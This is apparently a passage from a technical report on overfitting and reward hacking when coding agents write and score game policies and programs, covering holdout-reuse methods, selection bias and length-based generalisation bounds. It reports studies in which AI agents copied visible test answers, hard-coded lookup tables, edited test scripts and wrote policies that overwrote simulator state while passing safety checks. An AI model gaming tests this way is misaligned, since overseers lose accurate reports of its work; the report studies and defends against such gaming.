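Blum and Hardt show that scores can in fact go wrong when the proof fails. Their example is a contest in which participants predict hidden labels, each 0 or 1, and a public leaderboard shows the error rate. An attacker submits k random guesses, keeps those with an error rate of at most one half, and builds a final answer by majority vote among them. The kept guesses agree with the leaderboard's labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final answer beats chance on the leaderboard by an amount that grows like sqrt(k/n), compared with sqrt(ln k/n) for the best of k fixed guesses. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores. In a simulation with 4,000 leaderboard labels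 and 8,000 others, the final answer's error rate was far below 50% on the 4,000 and about 50% on the rest.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment closer to the way a coding agent works. Their training and held-out sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random attributes and a random label per example, so no method could truly predict better than 50%. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept only those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out data, and combined 500 of them into one classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets. The held-out score was too high because the analyst had already used the held-out data to choose the attributes. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which rotates the data used for testing, would not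 have prevented this. A coding agent runs the same risk if it tries many small rules on ten seeds, keeps every rule that raises the score, and then reports the whole program's score on those seeds.

### Giving away less about the held-out seeds

Using fresh seeds for every test would remove the problem, but would require more episodes. The alternative is to reuse a held-out set and limit how much the agent learns about it. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm for this called Thresholdout, which is easy to adapt to policies. The agent may study its development seeds freely, while a separate program runs each version on a pool of held-out seeds. If the version's mean scores on the development and held-out seeds differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the development mean, and the agent learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, the program returns the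 held-out mean with some random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops returning results. It also adds a little noise to the threshold, so that the agent can't work out individual held-out results from borderline cases.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier. Their theorem allows a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst rarely overfits. But for 20 questions, a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of one and 95% confidence, it requires about 1.1 million held-out seeds, compared with about 330 for 20 policies fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in the proof are not meant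 for direct use, and they used looser ones in the experiment.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It announces a new score only when a submission beats the best announced score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a margin of 0.1, it can announce only about eleven new scores, however many versions the agent submits. The agent therefore learns little about the held-out set, and the possible sequences of announcements are few enough to count. But the guarantee covers only the best score so far, with an error that shrinks like the cube root of ln(kn)/n.

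The margin is hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that computes it from the data. The margin is then the standard deviation of the example-by-example differences between the new submission and the old best, divided by the square root of n. For VizDoom with ten shared seeds and ρ = 0.75, a new program would have to win by about 21 points. This test is lenient, corresponding roughly to a 15% significance level, and Blum and Hardt describe it as a heuristic. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a contest on the competition website Kaggle and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, but that contest had little overfitting to begin with.

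*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a stricter variant on AI agents. Agents based on Claude Opus worked to improve machine-learning models on eight datasets. In one condition, they learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, they did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. For at most 50 submissions, seven improvements and 5,000 held-out examples, the general formula puts the true accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of the measured accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh. With ten seeds instead of 5,000 examples, these margins grow to 53 points and over 100, so one-bit answers can't make up for having too few seeds.

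The agents that saw full scores did not noticeably overfit either. This fits earlier evidence that Bertran and colleagues cite, including a 2019 study of over 100 Kaggle competitions that found little substantial overfitting. The worst cases in the theory arise when analysts combine chance results, either on purpose or through a very unlucky habit, and ordinary researchers seem to do this much less. Bertran and colleagues did make their agents overfit by giving them the individual validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. Of the 102 improvements recorded in that test, 38 scored over 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data.

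Weng's agents fall between these conditions. Nobody told them to exploit the seeds, but they read traces and watched videos of individual episodes. That is a sensible way to develop a policy, but neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder would protect a score on the same episodes, because both assume that the agent sees only their answers about the held-out data.

### The Ant and Atari scores

The effect can be measured in Weng's program for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The log in *Learning Beyond Gradients* ends with a score of 6,146.2 from one episode. A later rerun over five episodes had a mean of 6,005.5, a minimum of 5,776.8 and a maximum of 6,146.2. The maximum matches the logged score, so the two almost certainly come from the same episode, which would make the program's best-known score the best of five.

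The single-episode score is 141 points, or 2.3%, above the five-episode mean, which includes that favourable episode. The other four average about 5,970. The gap is too small to change the general impression of the program, although the mean is only a few points above the 6,000 in Weng's summary of "6000+". It matters more for the individual edits. The previous entry in Weng's table, also from a single episode, scored 6,054.5, so the final edit appeared to gain 92 points, less than the 141-point gap. The edit may have helped, but these scores are not enough to show that it did. They are also not enough to prove that selection caused the gap, since an episode picked at random would be the best of five one time in five.

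In the batch of 57 Atari games, the choice of summary has a much larger effect. Codex made six attempts at each game, three using the screen image and three using the console's memory. Weng converts the scores to a scale on which 1 is the human baseline and takes the median over the games. Choosing the better kind of input for each game gives a median of 0.83, while choosing the best single run gives 1.18. Two versions of PPO, a standard method for training neural networks to play, reached 0.80 and 0.98 in the same comparison, so the choice of summary determines whether Codex scores above or below the stronger version.

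The increase from 0.83 to 1.18 is not all selection bias, because the six attempts produced different programs and some are surely better than others. A user who can run six attempts can reasonably keep the best one. In a nearly deterministic game, a high score may also repeat exactly. If Weng had picked one program per game and then scored it on new episodes, 1.18 would be a fair estimate of what six attempts achieve. Comparing it with PPO is unfair unless PPO also gets the best of six runs. Even 0.83 involves a choice made after seeing the results. At about 9.7 million steps, near the end of the plotted comparison, the medians were 0.81 for the image runs and 0.59 for the memory runs. Weng presents 1.18 as a relaxed summary and says that it does not replace a strict comparison of training curves.

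### Karpathy's autoresearch

This way of choosing is now common outside games. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, described a system called autoresearch, in which a coding agent edits the training code of a small language model. The agent trains the model for a short fixed time and keeps the edit only if the result improves. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training.

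Such a loop can keep changes that do nothing. Suppose that no edit matters and scores differ only because each run has fresh noise. The second run then has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. These chances add up to about six new bests in 700 experiments. The agent kept 20 changes, so luck is unlikely to account for all of them, but it could account for a few. If many of the edits were harmful, luck would account for fewer.

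Garry's List, a commentary site, reproduces a chart of 83 autoresearch experiments with 15 kept results. The kept changes include halving the batch size, adding a short warm-up and raising one learning rate from 0.6 to 0.8. The site concludes that "every green dot helped", meaning every kept change. By the same calculation, noise alone should produce about four new bests, so the chart doesn't show that each kept change helped. It also doesn't show that the agent was right to discard all the others, as the site claims, because a useful change can have an unlucky run.

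The best evidence that the improvements were real is that they also worked on a larger model. Karpathy applied the 20 changes to it, and Kahn reports that it trained 11% faster. The newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* says that the changes were moved from a 12-layer to a 24-layer model, and that the time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, an older language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Noise in the small model's runs could not have produced this gain. But 11% is the combined effect of all 20 changes, so several of them could have no effect.

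A training script has its own random seed, which sets the model's starting weights among other things. If the agent can edit that seed, it can try a few values and keep the one with the lowest loss. The loop would record this as an improvement, although the method has not changed. Running the old and new versions of the script on several further seeds would show that the gain came from the seed.

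Prime Intellect built a check of this kind into its own contest after agents in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. To claim a record, an agent must train its recipe on eight fixed seeds that it cannot alter, and the mean loss must be below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the official target of 3.28. With this margin, a recipe that only just misses the target has about a 0.1% chance of passing by luck on a single claim. An agent that submitted 50 such recipes would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming their results were independent.

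Noise also led agents to discard good ideas. Prime Intellect found that weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed, while stronger ones tested borderline results on three seeds and ran all eight only when the odds justified it. The company's ranking of 18 AI models also has a selection effect. It started at least three runs for most models, picked the best after 24 hours and continued it if it looked promising. A model with more runs, or more erratic ones, is therefore more likely to rank high, even if its average run is no better.

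## Policies that pass the test without doing the task

GenProg, an early system that repaired programs by random variation and selection, once had to sort lists. The test checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg's solution returned an empty list. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes this as perhaps the first recorded case of its kind in programming. An empty list is always in order, so running the same test on new lists would not have exposed the failure.

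Fresh seeds distinguish such a *test loophole*, a good score without the behaviour the test was meant to measure, from seed overfitting, because only the loophole's high score survives on them. A program that had stored the sorted versions of ten test lists would fail on the eleventh, but GenProg's program would keep passing, and each new list would make the tester more confident in a wrong conclusion.

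To see why more seeds do not help, write V(p) for how well policy p does the intended task, on the same scale as its score. The total error of the measured score then splits into two parts:

Ĵ(p) − V(p) = [Ĵ(p) − J(p)] + [J(p) − V(p)].

The first bracket is the difference between the measured score and the true score, and it shrinks towards zero as the tester adds fresh seeds. The second is the difference between the true score and how well the policy does the intended task, V(p), and it does not depend on the number of seeds. Nobody can calculate V(p) directly, because a designer who had a formula for it would have used it as the score.

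Testing a policy on fresh seeds sometimes gives a mixed result. If the policy exploits a bug that only some maps contain, its score will fall but not collapse.

### Three cases in the ball-catching game

In the earlier toy game, a ball falls once, to the left or right, and a catch scores 1. The designer wants a policy that watches the ball and moves the paddle under it.

If the simulator picks the side in advance and stores it in a variable, a policy that reads the variable catches every ball on every seed without using the screen. Whether this is a loophole depends on what the designer allows a policy to read. Weng's final VizDoom program doesn't use such information, while other researchers deliberately give their policies the full state.

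Suppose the scoring code has a bug that adds a point for every frame in which the ball touches the paddle. A policy that juggles the ball may score 3 in a game where the designer thought the maximum was 1. Hardly anyone would defend this score. The problem is fairly easy to notice, either in a video or because the score is too high, and correcting the scoring code and running the policy again fixes it.

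In the last case, the simulator draws the ball two pixels to the left of its real position, and the policy adds two pixels before it moves. The policy tracks the ball and catches it on every fresh seed, but it might miss in a simulator that drew the ball correctly. Weng's Breakout policy corrects for its one-step delay in much the same way.

People disagree about this last case because they use simulators for different purposes. If the aim is a high score in this particular game, the correction is part of playing well, and a human player would also adapt to the machine. But an engineer who uses the simulator as a stand-in for a real robot wants a policy that works on the robot, where the two pixels may do harm. Guidance on AI evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the AI model broke an explicit rule or should have known better.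 By that definition, the same two pixels are acceptable in one test and a loophole in another. But designers rarely write down what they intend about such details, so the dispute often starts after someone has published the score.

Clear rules would settle some of these disputes in advance, but they can be too strict as well as too loose. CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, gives an example in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. A rule in one of its security tests forbade agents to look up "any additional information" about a flaw, although human researchers would normally read the program's source code. CAISI rewrote the rule to allow the source code and forbid published solutions. A rule against using any regularity of the simulator would also be too strict, because a policy can't predict where a ball will land without relying on how the simulator moves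 it.

### Policies that change their simulator

A policy that runs inside the simulator's process may be able to do more than read hidden variables. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* examined this risk in Cleanup, a game in which ten players collect apples that grow back only while somebody cleans a river. At every step, the simulator passes each policy the live environment object, which contains the positions of all players, apples and waste. This access is deliberate, so that policies can plan routes and divide the territory among themselves.

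The study found no evidence that the language models' policies exploited the environment in the ordinary runs of Cleanup and a second game. This is only mildly reassuring, because each run had just three rounds of refinement, the paper doesn't describe how anyone looked for exploits, and the prompt told the models to use only the listed attributes and helper functions.

Later in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to find ways to cheat, and it wrote five policies that altered the simulator's data. In each test, one player ran a cheating policy and the other nine ran an ordinary one. When the ordinary policy was to walk to the nearest apple, an honest player earned 17 points and the exploits earned between 34 and 1,000, the maximum possible in 1,000 steps. With a better ordinary policy, an honest player earned 104 points. Four of the exploits earned between 765 and 1,000, but the fifth, which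 disabled the other players, gained nothing because those players had been cleaning the river.

All five policies passed the safety checks. One check searched the code for dangerous operations such as opening files, and the other ran the policy for 50 steps to see whether it crashed. Neither check distinguished reading a value from overwriting it. Some exploits also improved the measures of group welfare that the study used alongside the reward. The policy that made apples appear scored higher on efficiency than any policy the models had written in the ordinary runs, so someone checking those measures for signs of cheating would have rated it the best policy. None of the five exploits depended on a particular seed.

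*Beyond Scalar Rewards* lists three standard defences. The simulator can give the policy a read-only view of the state. It can compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of the state before and after the policy's turn, and stop the episode if the two differ. Or it can run the policy in a separate process and exchange only observations and actions. The hash detects tampering but doesn't prevent it, and it neither detects nor prevents reading. A read-only view also lets the policy read hidden variables unless the designer leaves them out.

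These limits do little harm in an Atari game, where the policy needs only the screen. They do more harm in Cleanup, where a policy can use the full state to divide the territory well, not only to cheat. A read-only copy of the state would keep most of that benefit, but someone has to decide which variables a fair policy may read.

### Pressure to raise a visible score

Limits on the policy do not restrict the agent that writes it. The agent usually has the test files in its working directory, and if it can edit them or the data they use, it can raise the score without improving the policy. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a common version of this, in which the answers to a visible test are in the workspace and a user keeps asking for a better score.

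One pilot experiment used 1,000 census records: 600 for training, 200 for a public test whose answers the agent could read, and 200 for a private test it could not see. In each round, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a script that predicted one attribute of each person, then was told its public score and asked to improve the script again. In all ten runs, the agent used the public answers as a shortcut. Public accuracy reached 100% every time, while private accuracy stayed near 81%. On average, GPT-5.4 first did this in round 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6.

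The main experiment ran 13 models three times each on 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle contests, for a total of 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds. A language model judged whether each round exploited the public answers. It agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 92% of a sample, and most of its errors were missed exploits. Chen and colleagues report 403 exploitative runs in their results, about 30% of the total, but 462 in their conclusion. The figure of 403 is more plausible, because the rates for the two most exploitative families, 61.0% for GPT models and 27.3% for Claude models, account for about 388 runs, and the remaining models rarely exploited.

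The private score in this design uses new examples and withholds their answers. Only withholding the answers catches a script that copies the answer column, because the script would still score 100% on new examples if the file included their answers. Similarly, running a policy on fresh seeds in the same simulator doesn't reveal that it reads hidden state, because it can still read that state.

The size of the gap between public and private scores does not show how serious the exploit was. On a task about rewriting Russian text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers and scored 1.00 in public and 0.97 in private. Without the shortcut it scored 0.97 on both, so the copying barely affected the private score because the agent had an ordinary method that worked nearly as well. On a task about locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 also copied the answers and scored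 1.00 in public and 0.00 in private.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of pressure by varying the tone of the user's messages, from "Nice improvement" to insults. For each tone, they ran four of the models once on each of three tasks, for a total of 12 runs. The table shows private performance as a rank among the compared runs, scaled so that higher is better.

| Tone of the user | Runs that exploited by round 5 | Mean round of first exploit | Private performance |
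|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 25.0% | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 58.3% | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Demanding (the default) | 75.0% | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 41.7% | 12.17 | 0.31 |

More pressure mostly led to earlier exploitation and worse private results. The abusive tone was an exception, but it differed from the demanding tone by only four runs in 12, which could be chance.

The wording of the task had a larger effect. Under the default prompt, all 12 runs exploited the answers at some point. When Chen and colleagues added that the public examples were a held-out test and not training data, nine still did. In one of those nine, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the reminder, stated that it should not train on the answers, and then copied them into its submission. An explicit ban on using the answers for training, tuning or prediction reduced the number of runs that did so to one. The ban clearly worked, but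 the remaining rate is uncertain with only 12 runs (95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 38%).

The prompt for Weng's batch of 57 Atari games both told the agent to keep going and banned the use of hidden state. The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that such a ban is worth including. A ban is still weaker than removing access to the hidden state, because a single run that ignores the ban may score highest, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring version will then keep that one.

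### Visible features, hidden combinations

An agent can also pass its tests without copying anything, if the tests cover too little of the task. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this with 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a visible set of tests, each of which exercises one feature. A hidden set then combines the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test uses all of them in a single query. A reference program passes both sets, so the tests are at least possible to satisfy. Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as

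Δ = pass rate on the visible tests − pass rate on the hidden tests.

Over about 2,000 runs, nearly all agents came close to a perfect visible score, but hidden scores varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with task size, measured in lines of the reference program. In their summary, Zhao and colleagues report that it grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Their detailed analysis gives 27 points, a figure that refers to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

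In the most extreme case, the task was to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected by visible score, so it discarded the real compiler in favour of the table. Selecting this way also favours lucky policies when scores are noisy, but the table's higher score did not depend on luck.

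The lookup table is more like a seed branch than GenProg's empty list, because its score disappears on new programs. Work on coding agents usually calls both kinds of failure "reward hacking", which makes the literature hard to apply to policies. A hidden test of the same kind as the visible ones would have exposed the table but not the database programs. Most of those programs had separate code for each feature and failed only when the features had to share information. One passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

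That program wasn't cheating in any ordinary sense. In the selection of programs they inspected, Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and incomplete programs were common, so their gap mostly measures how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the work. This also explains why they found smaller gaps among stronger models, while Chen and colleagues, in *Chasing the Public Score*, found more exploitation among stronger models, with a rank correlation of up to 0.77 between a model's private performance and its exploitation rate. A stronger model may well be both more likely to use an answer left in view and better at building a database whose parts work together.

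Zhao and colleagues tried making the visible tests more like the hidden ones. When they added tests that combine features, the gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly moved on several others. The agent could see from the added tests what was missing, but this helped only where it was able to supply it.

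Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under human supervision, using a well-known suite of over 900 programs to test it. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost the whole difference came from invalid programs, which a compiler should reject and this one accepted. The suite contained only valid programs, so nobody had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones, and adding more valid programs would not have revealed the fault.

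### Three ways to detect an exploit

Gabor and colleagues compared hidden tests with two other ways of detecting code that passes the tests without solving the problem. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a directory with the problem, a file for the solution, the visible test cases and the script that ran them. The agents could edit all of these files. To detect cheating, the researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, recorded any change to the test files, and had language models judge the final code. People reviewed whatever any of these methods flagged. The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025.

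On the 145 problems with sound tests, clear exploitation was rare. Codex stored test answers in its solution on 0.7% of them, Claude Code on 2.1% and Gemini on none, though Gemini altered the test script once. Claude Code also submitted "heuristic" solutions, shortcuts that work for many inputs but not all, on 20.7% of these problems. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex stored answers on four of those, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but unfair tests evidently make exploits more likely.

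| Detector | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Four honest solutions that were too slow or overlooked a special case | Three heuristic solutions that passed every test |
| Tracking edits to test files | Deletions of the test script after a correct solution | Anything written into the solution itself |
| GPT-5 as judge, sound tests only | One honest solution with an adjustable parameter | None known |

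The judge did best in this comparison, but the conditions favored it. The collection had only 12 confirmed positives, and GPT-5 missed two of them, both on a problem with a faulty test. People reviewed only the flagged solutions and some spot checks, so an exploit that escaped every method would not appear in the table. The judge also saw only the problem and the final code, so it would have missed an agent that left its solution untouched and weakened the test script. This is a good reason to track file edits too. The programs were also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite other work in which model judges did much worse on large code bases.

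Exploitation rates depend heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models on chains of tool-based tasks that also have honest solutions. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 30% when they left the answers in the workspace and had the user keep pressing for more. These percentages can't serve as estimates for agents that write game policies.

### From programming tests to policies

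A loop that keeps the version with the best visible score will also keep any exploit that produces that score, whether the program is a compiler or a Breakout player. Zhao and colleagues saw no reliable improvement from longer searches, and in an earlier study reprinted with *SpecBench*, longer searches made the problem worse. Agents in that study spent up to 100 steps trying to speed up small routines for graphics processors. At step 10, the share of tasks with a faster routine was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training of a whole model. By step 100, the gap had grown to 57.8 points.

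The same study includes a test close to heuristic learning, in which agents worked on improving programs for ten problems in scheduling, packing and similar fields, and saw their scores on a limited set of instances. In 46.8% of the attempts, the visible score improved while the score on the full hidden set did not. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but under this report's definitions it is overfitting to the development instances, and testing on fresh instances exposes it. For the graphics routines the figure was 73.8%, but some of those were probably real improvements, because a routine that takes 1% of the training time can become twice as fast without measurably reducing the total.

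They also had the agents review their own history for signs of exploitation whenever the visible score improved. This lowered the rate for graphics routines from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it for the scheduling and packing problems from 44.1% to 64.8%. Self-review therefore can't reliably replace a test hidden from the agent.

Other findings apply poorly to game policies. A programming contest problem has a correct general solution, so a heuristic that handles most inputs is a defect, but a game policy is normally a heuristic that nobody expects to be perfect on every seed. The one legitimate solution that GPT-5 flagged on a sound problem had an adjustable parameter, and Weng's policies have many of these. A judge with the same instructions might flag every policy, so it would need a list of what to look for, such as access to the seed, stored routes and forbidden variables. CAISI found that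 its model reviewers became more reliable when they received the intended solution and examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

The hidden tests in SpecBench combine familiar features in new ways. Fresh seeds test a policy on new combinations only to the extent that the simulator varies conditions from seed to seed. Even if the agent never sees those seeds, they run in the same simulator, so a policy that exploits one of its bugs can still pass.

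### A test with a ceiling below 100%

A designer can also build the test so that too high a score reveals an exploit. *Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* proposes a method called CapCode, which constructs programming tests with a random element so that the best score a fair program can achieve is below 100%. A score well above that cap is evidence of cheating.

The ball-catching game shows why this works. If the rules are changed so that the paddle must commit to a side before the ball's side is revealed, and that side is drawn at random for each seed, the best fair policy catches half the balls on average. Its chance of catching all ten balls on ten seeds is 1 in 1,024. A policy that does so was either lucky or had the answers, perhaps from reading the stored variable or memorising the ten seeds. The high score on the development seeds is enough to detect either method, without fresh seeds.

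The tester has to allow for selection here too. If an agent tries 20 fair versions, the chance that at least one catches all ten balls rises to as much as 2%. With 15 seeds, the chance that at least one catches every ball falls below 0.1%.

*Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* reports that CapCode detected cheating on several datasets and still ranked models in the same order. It also introduces CapReward, which discourages a model from optimising beyond the cap during training, and reports that this reduced cheating. The counterpart in heuristic learning would be a loop that flags a score far above the cap and does not save that version as the new best.

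The method requires a known cap, and most games don't have one. A fair policy can reach Breakout's maximum of 864, so that score doesn't show whether a policy cheated. A cap also doesn't help detect an exploit that scores below it. In Cleanup, the policy that disabled its rivals among the simpler players scored 103, about the same as the 104 scored by an honest player among the better ones. Both scores are far below what a policy would get by collecting an apple on every one of 1,000 steps, which would look suspicious to anyone who knew how slowly apples grow back.

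## Simplification: what shorter code does and does not show

The prompt for Weng's batch of 57 Atari games, summarised in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, required the agent to simplify its code after every new best score. The agent could keep the shorter version only after checking that the score had not fallen. Simplifying could mean deleting a branch that no longer did anything, merging two patches for the same kind of failure, or replacing several special cases with one formula.

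### Maintenance and statistics

Weng's main reason for simplifying is maintenance. People who maintained rule-based programs by hand would add a rule for one case, find that it broke another, add another condition, and eventually be afraid to delete anything. Weng expects the same to happen to a coding agent's program if it only grows. Weng uses "coupling complexity" to mean the number of interdependent states, rules, tests and past constraints the agent must keep track of to make a single edit. If the program is never compressed, this number will eventually exceed what the agent can handle. Weng offers this as a working hypothesis and reports no test of it.

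Weng points out that length is a poor measure of coupling complexity. An agent may find a 500-line policy with clean modules and good tests much easier to maintain than an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other.

The other reason for simplifying is statistical, and it depends on code length. A short program has little room to store accidental details of the development seeds, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for its high score. Making code easier to maintain and making it shorter can require opposite edits. Splitting a dense formula into named steps makes code easier to maintain but longer, while packing a stored route into one compressed string makes it shorter but unreadable. Weng lists simplification among the checks on overfitting but doesn't give the statistical argument, which comes from learning theory.

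### A limit on the gap from program length

The argument requires a score between 0 and 1, which for Breakout can be the points divided by 864. It also requires n development seeds, drawn independently from the distribution D, and a code, meaning a rule that translates strings of bits into programs. The code must be chosen before the seeds are drawn. Plain Python text at seven bits per character works if every program ends with a special end marker, so that no program's string is the beginning of another's.

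Imagine writing the bits by tossing a coin. The chance of producing one particular program of b bits is 2⁻ᵇ, and because the tosses can spell out only one program, these chances add up to at most 1 over all programs. For any single program, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured score exceeds the true score by more than ε with a chance of at most exp(−2nε²). Let d be the total chance of error that one is willing to accept, and allot d × 2⁻ᵇ of it to each program of b bits. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to that allotment and solving for ε gives

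ε = sqrt((b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n)).

The allotments add up to at most d, so with probability at least 1 − d, no program has a generalisation gap larger than the ε for its length.

This guarantee holds even if the agent has seen every score, trace and video, because it covers every program that anyone could write, including the one the agent ends up with. The earlier attempt to count every possible history of feedback failed because of traces, but they don't weaken this guarantee, since they can only affect which of the covered programs the agent picks.

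The b bits must include everything that affects the policy's actions. The command for Weng's 864-point Breakout score passes 14 tuning values to the script, and the published files for Montezuma's Revenge keep the macro-actions in a separate file. Counting only the lines of the main script would miss both. If the agent extends a library after studying its failures, the b bits must also include any new helper function the policy uses, even if the call to it takes only one line.

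### A route that is shorter than a controller

The Montezuma route has 86 macro-actions. If each is one of 18 joystick and button actions held for one of 64 durations, there are 1,152 possibilities per macro-action. Encoding each macro-action then takes 10.17 bits, and the whole route takes about 875 bits. The table compares the route with other programs at d = 0.05. For the other programs, it counts seven bits per character, and it assumes 30 characters per line for the two policies.

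| Program | Bits | Limit on the gap with ten seeds | Seeds for a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "return LEFT", from the ball-catching game | 77 | 1.7 | 2,800 |
| Montezuma route | 875 | 5.5 | 30,500 |
| Loop breaker from the Breakout policy | 1,785 | 7.9 | 62,000 |
| A policy of 80 lines | 16,800 | 24 | 580,000 |
| A policy of 500 lines | 105,000 | 60 | 3.6 million |

Every limit in the ten-seed column is at least 1, so it rules nothing out, because a gap can't exceed 1. With ten seeds, the formula gives a limit below 1 only for programs of up to 24 bits, or three characters of Python. The longer programs may still have tiny gaps, so this doesn't show that they overfit, but their length doesn't guarantee a small gap. Testing one finished program on fresh seeds takes far fewer seeds than getting a useful limit from its length. By the same inequality, about 150 held-out seeds limit the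 error to 0.1 at the same confidence, whatever the program's length.

The twelve-line loop breaker in the Breakout policy takes twice as many bits as the entire Montezuma route. An agent that always preferred the shorter of two programs with equal scores would choose a stored route over a real controller whenever the route was shorter. In *SpecBench*, the lookup table was less than half as long as the real C compiler and had a higher visible score, so a rule that keeps the shorter version if the score holds would have replaced the compiler with the table.

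Code that exploits a test loophole, such as GenProg's empty list, can be even shorter. The bound does not rule out such code, because it limits only the generalisation gap.

For a long program, ε is roughly proportional to the square root of b/n, so halving the code tightens the limit as much as doubling the number of seeds. At the seed counts in Weng's experiments, the limit is too loose to be informative even after halving the code.

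### Length depends on the language

The comparison between the loop breaker and the route was not quite fair, because much of the loop breaker's length comes from names such as "stuck_trigger_steps". With one-letter names, it would be much shorter and behave the same. In a language with a built-in command for escaping loops, it might take a few dozen bits.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the error bound depends on how program length is measured. The paper studies programs that sort inputs into two classes, such as prime and not prime, and its bound applies to programs that fit every training example. One compact reference program implements a rule based on a cellular automaton. With 100,000 examples, counting the program's characters guarantees an error of at most 1.5%, while counting its Python tokens (names, numbers and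 symbols) guarantees at most 0.6%.

The bound doesn't explain why Singhal and colleagues' method works, either. They gave the language model only 100 training examples, and at that number the 1.5% limit grows a thousandfold, far above 100%, so it is meaningless. GPT-5 with tools still found a program for this rule that classified all 10,000 test inputs correctly. This is probably because the language model tends to propose sensible programs, and because the researchers chose among at most five of them by their error on 100 separate examples, without considering length. The model never saw the results on those examples, so the bound for candidates fixed in advance applies. With 95% confidence, the chosen program's accuracy is overstated by at most 15 percentage points.

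A language model could also define the encoding, provided it was fixed before the seeds were drawn. A program to which the model assigns probability q would take about log₂(1/q) bits. Ordinary code is predictable, so it would become much shorter, while the arbitrary timings of a stored route would hardly compress. This would shift the ranking in favor of ordinary code over stored routes. But even at one bit per character, an 80-line policy would take 2,400 bits and need about 83,000 seeds for a limit of 0.1.

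Occam's razor can refer to two different claims. The first is that, of two programs that would do equally well on fresh seeds, the shorter is preferable because it is easier to read and maintain. Few people would object to this, and Weng's maintenance argument depends only on this claim. The second is that, of two programs with equal scores on the development seeds, the shorter will do better on fresh ones. The bound does not prove this. It gives the shorter program a tighter limit on the gap, but that program's actual gap can still be larger. The limit depends on the length of the string assigned to a program before the seeds are drawn, so a very complicated program assigned a short string would get the same guarantee as a simple program with a string of that length. Researchers disagree about how far simplicity and generality go together in practice, and a study of evolved programs discussed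 below cites Pedro Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm* on that debate.

Tuned constants are a problem under any measure of length because they add so little to it. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 values. If those values behaved like 1,024 equally good versions of the VizDoom program, the one that scored best on ten seeds would appear more than 90 points better than it is, and the code would be no longer than with any other value. Garnier and colleagues publish a controller for a falling liquid film that fits in a few lines and contains weights such as 0.5847514 and 0.9217264. They warn against reading the coefficients as a physical model. Rounding the weights to two digits and scoring both versions on fresh seeds would show whether the other five digits affect performance.

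### Which code the rule removes

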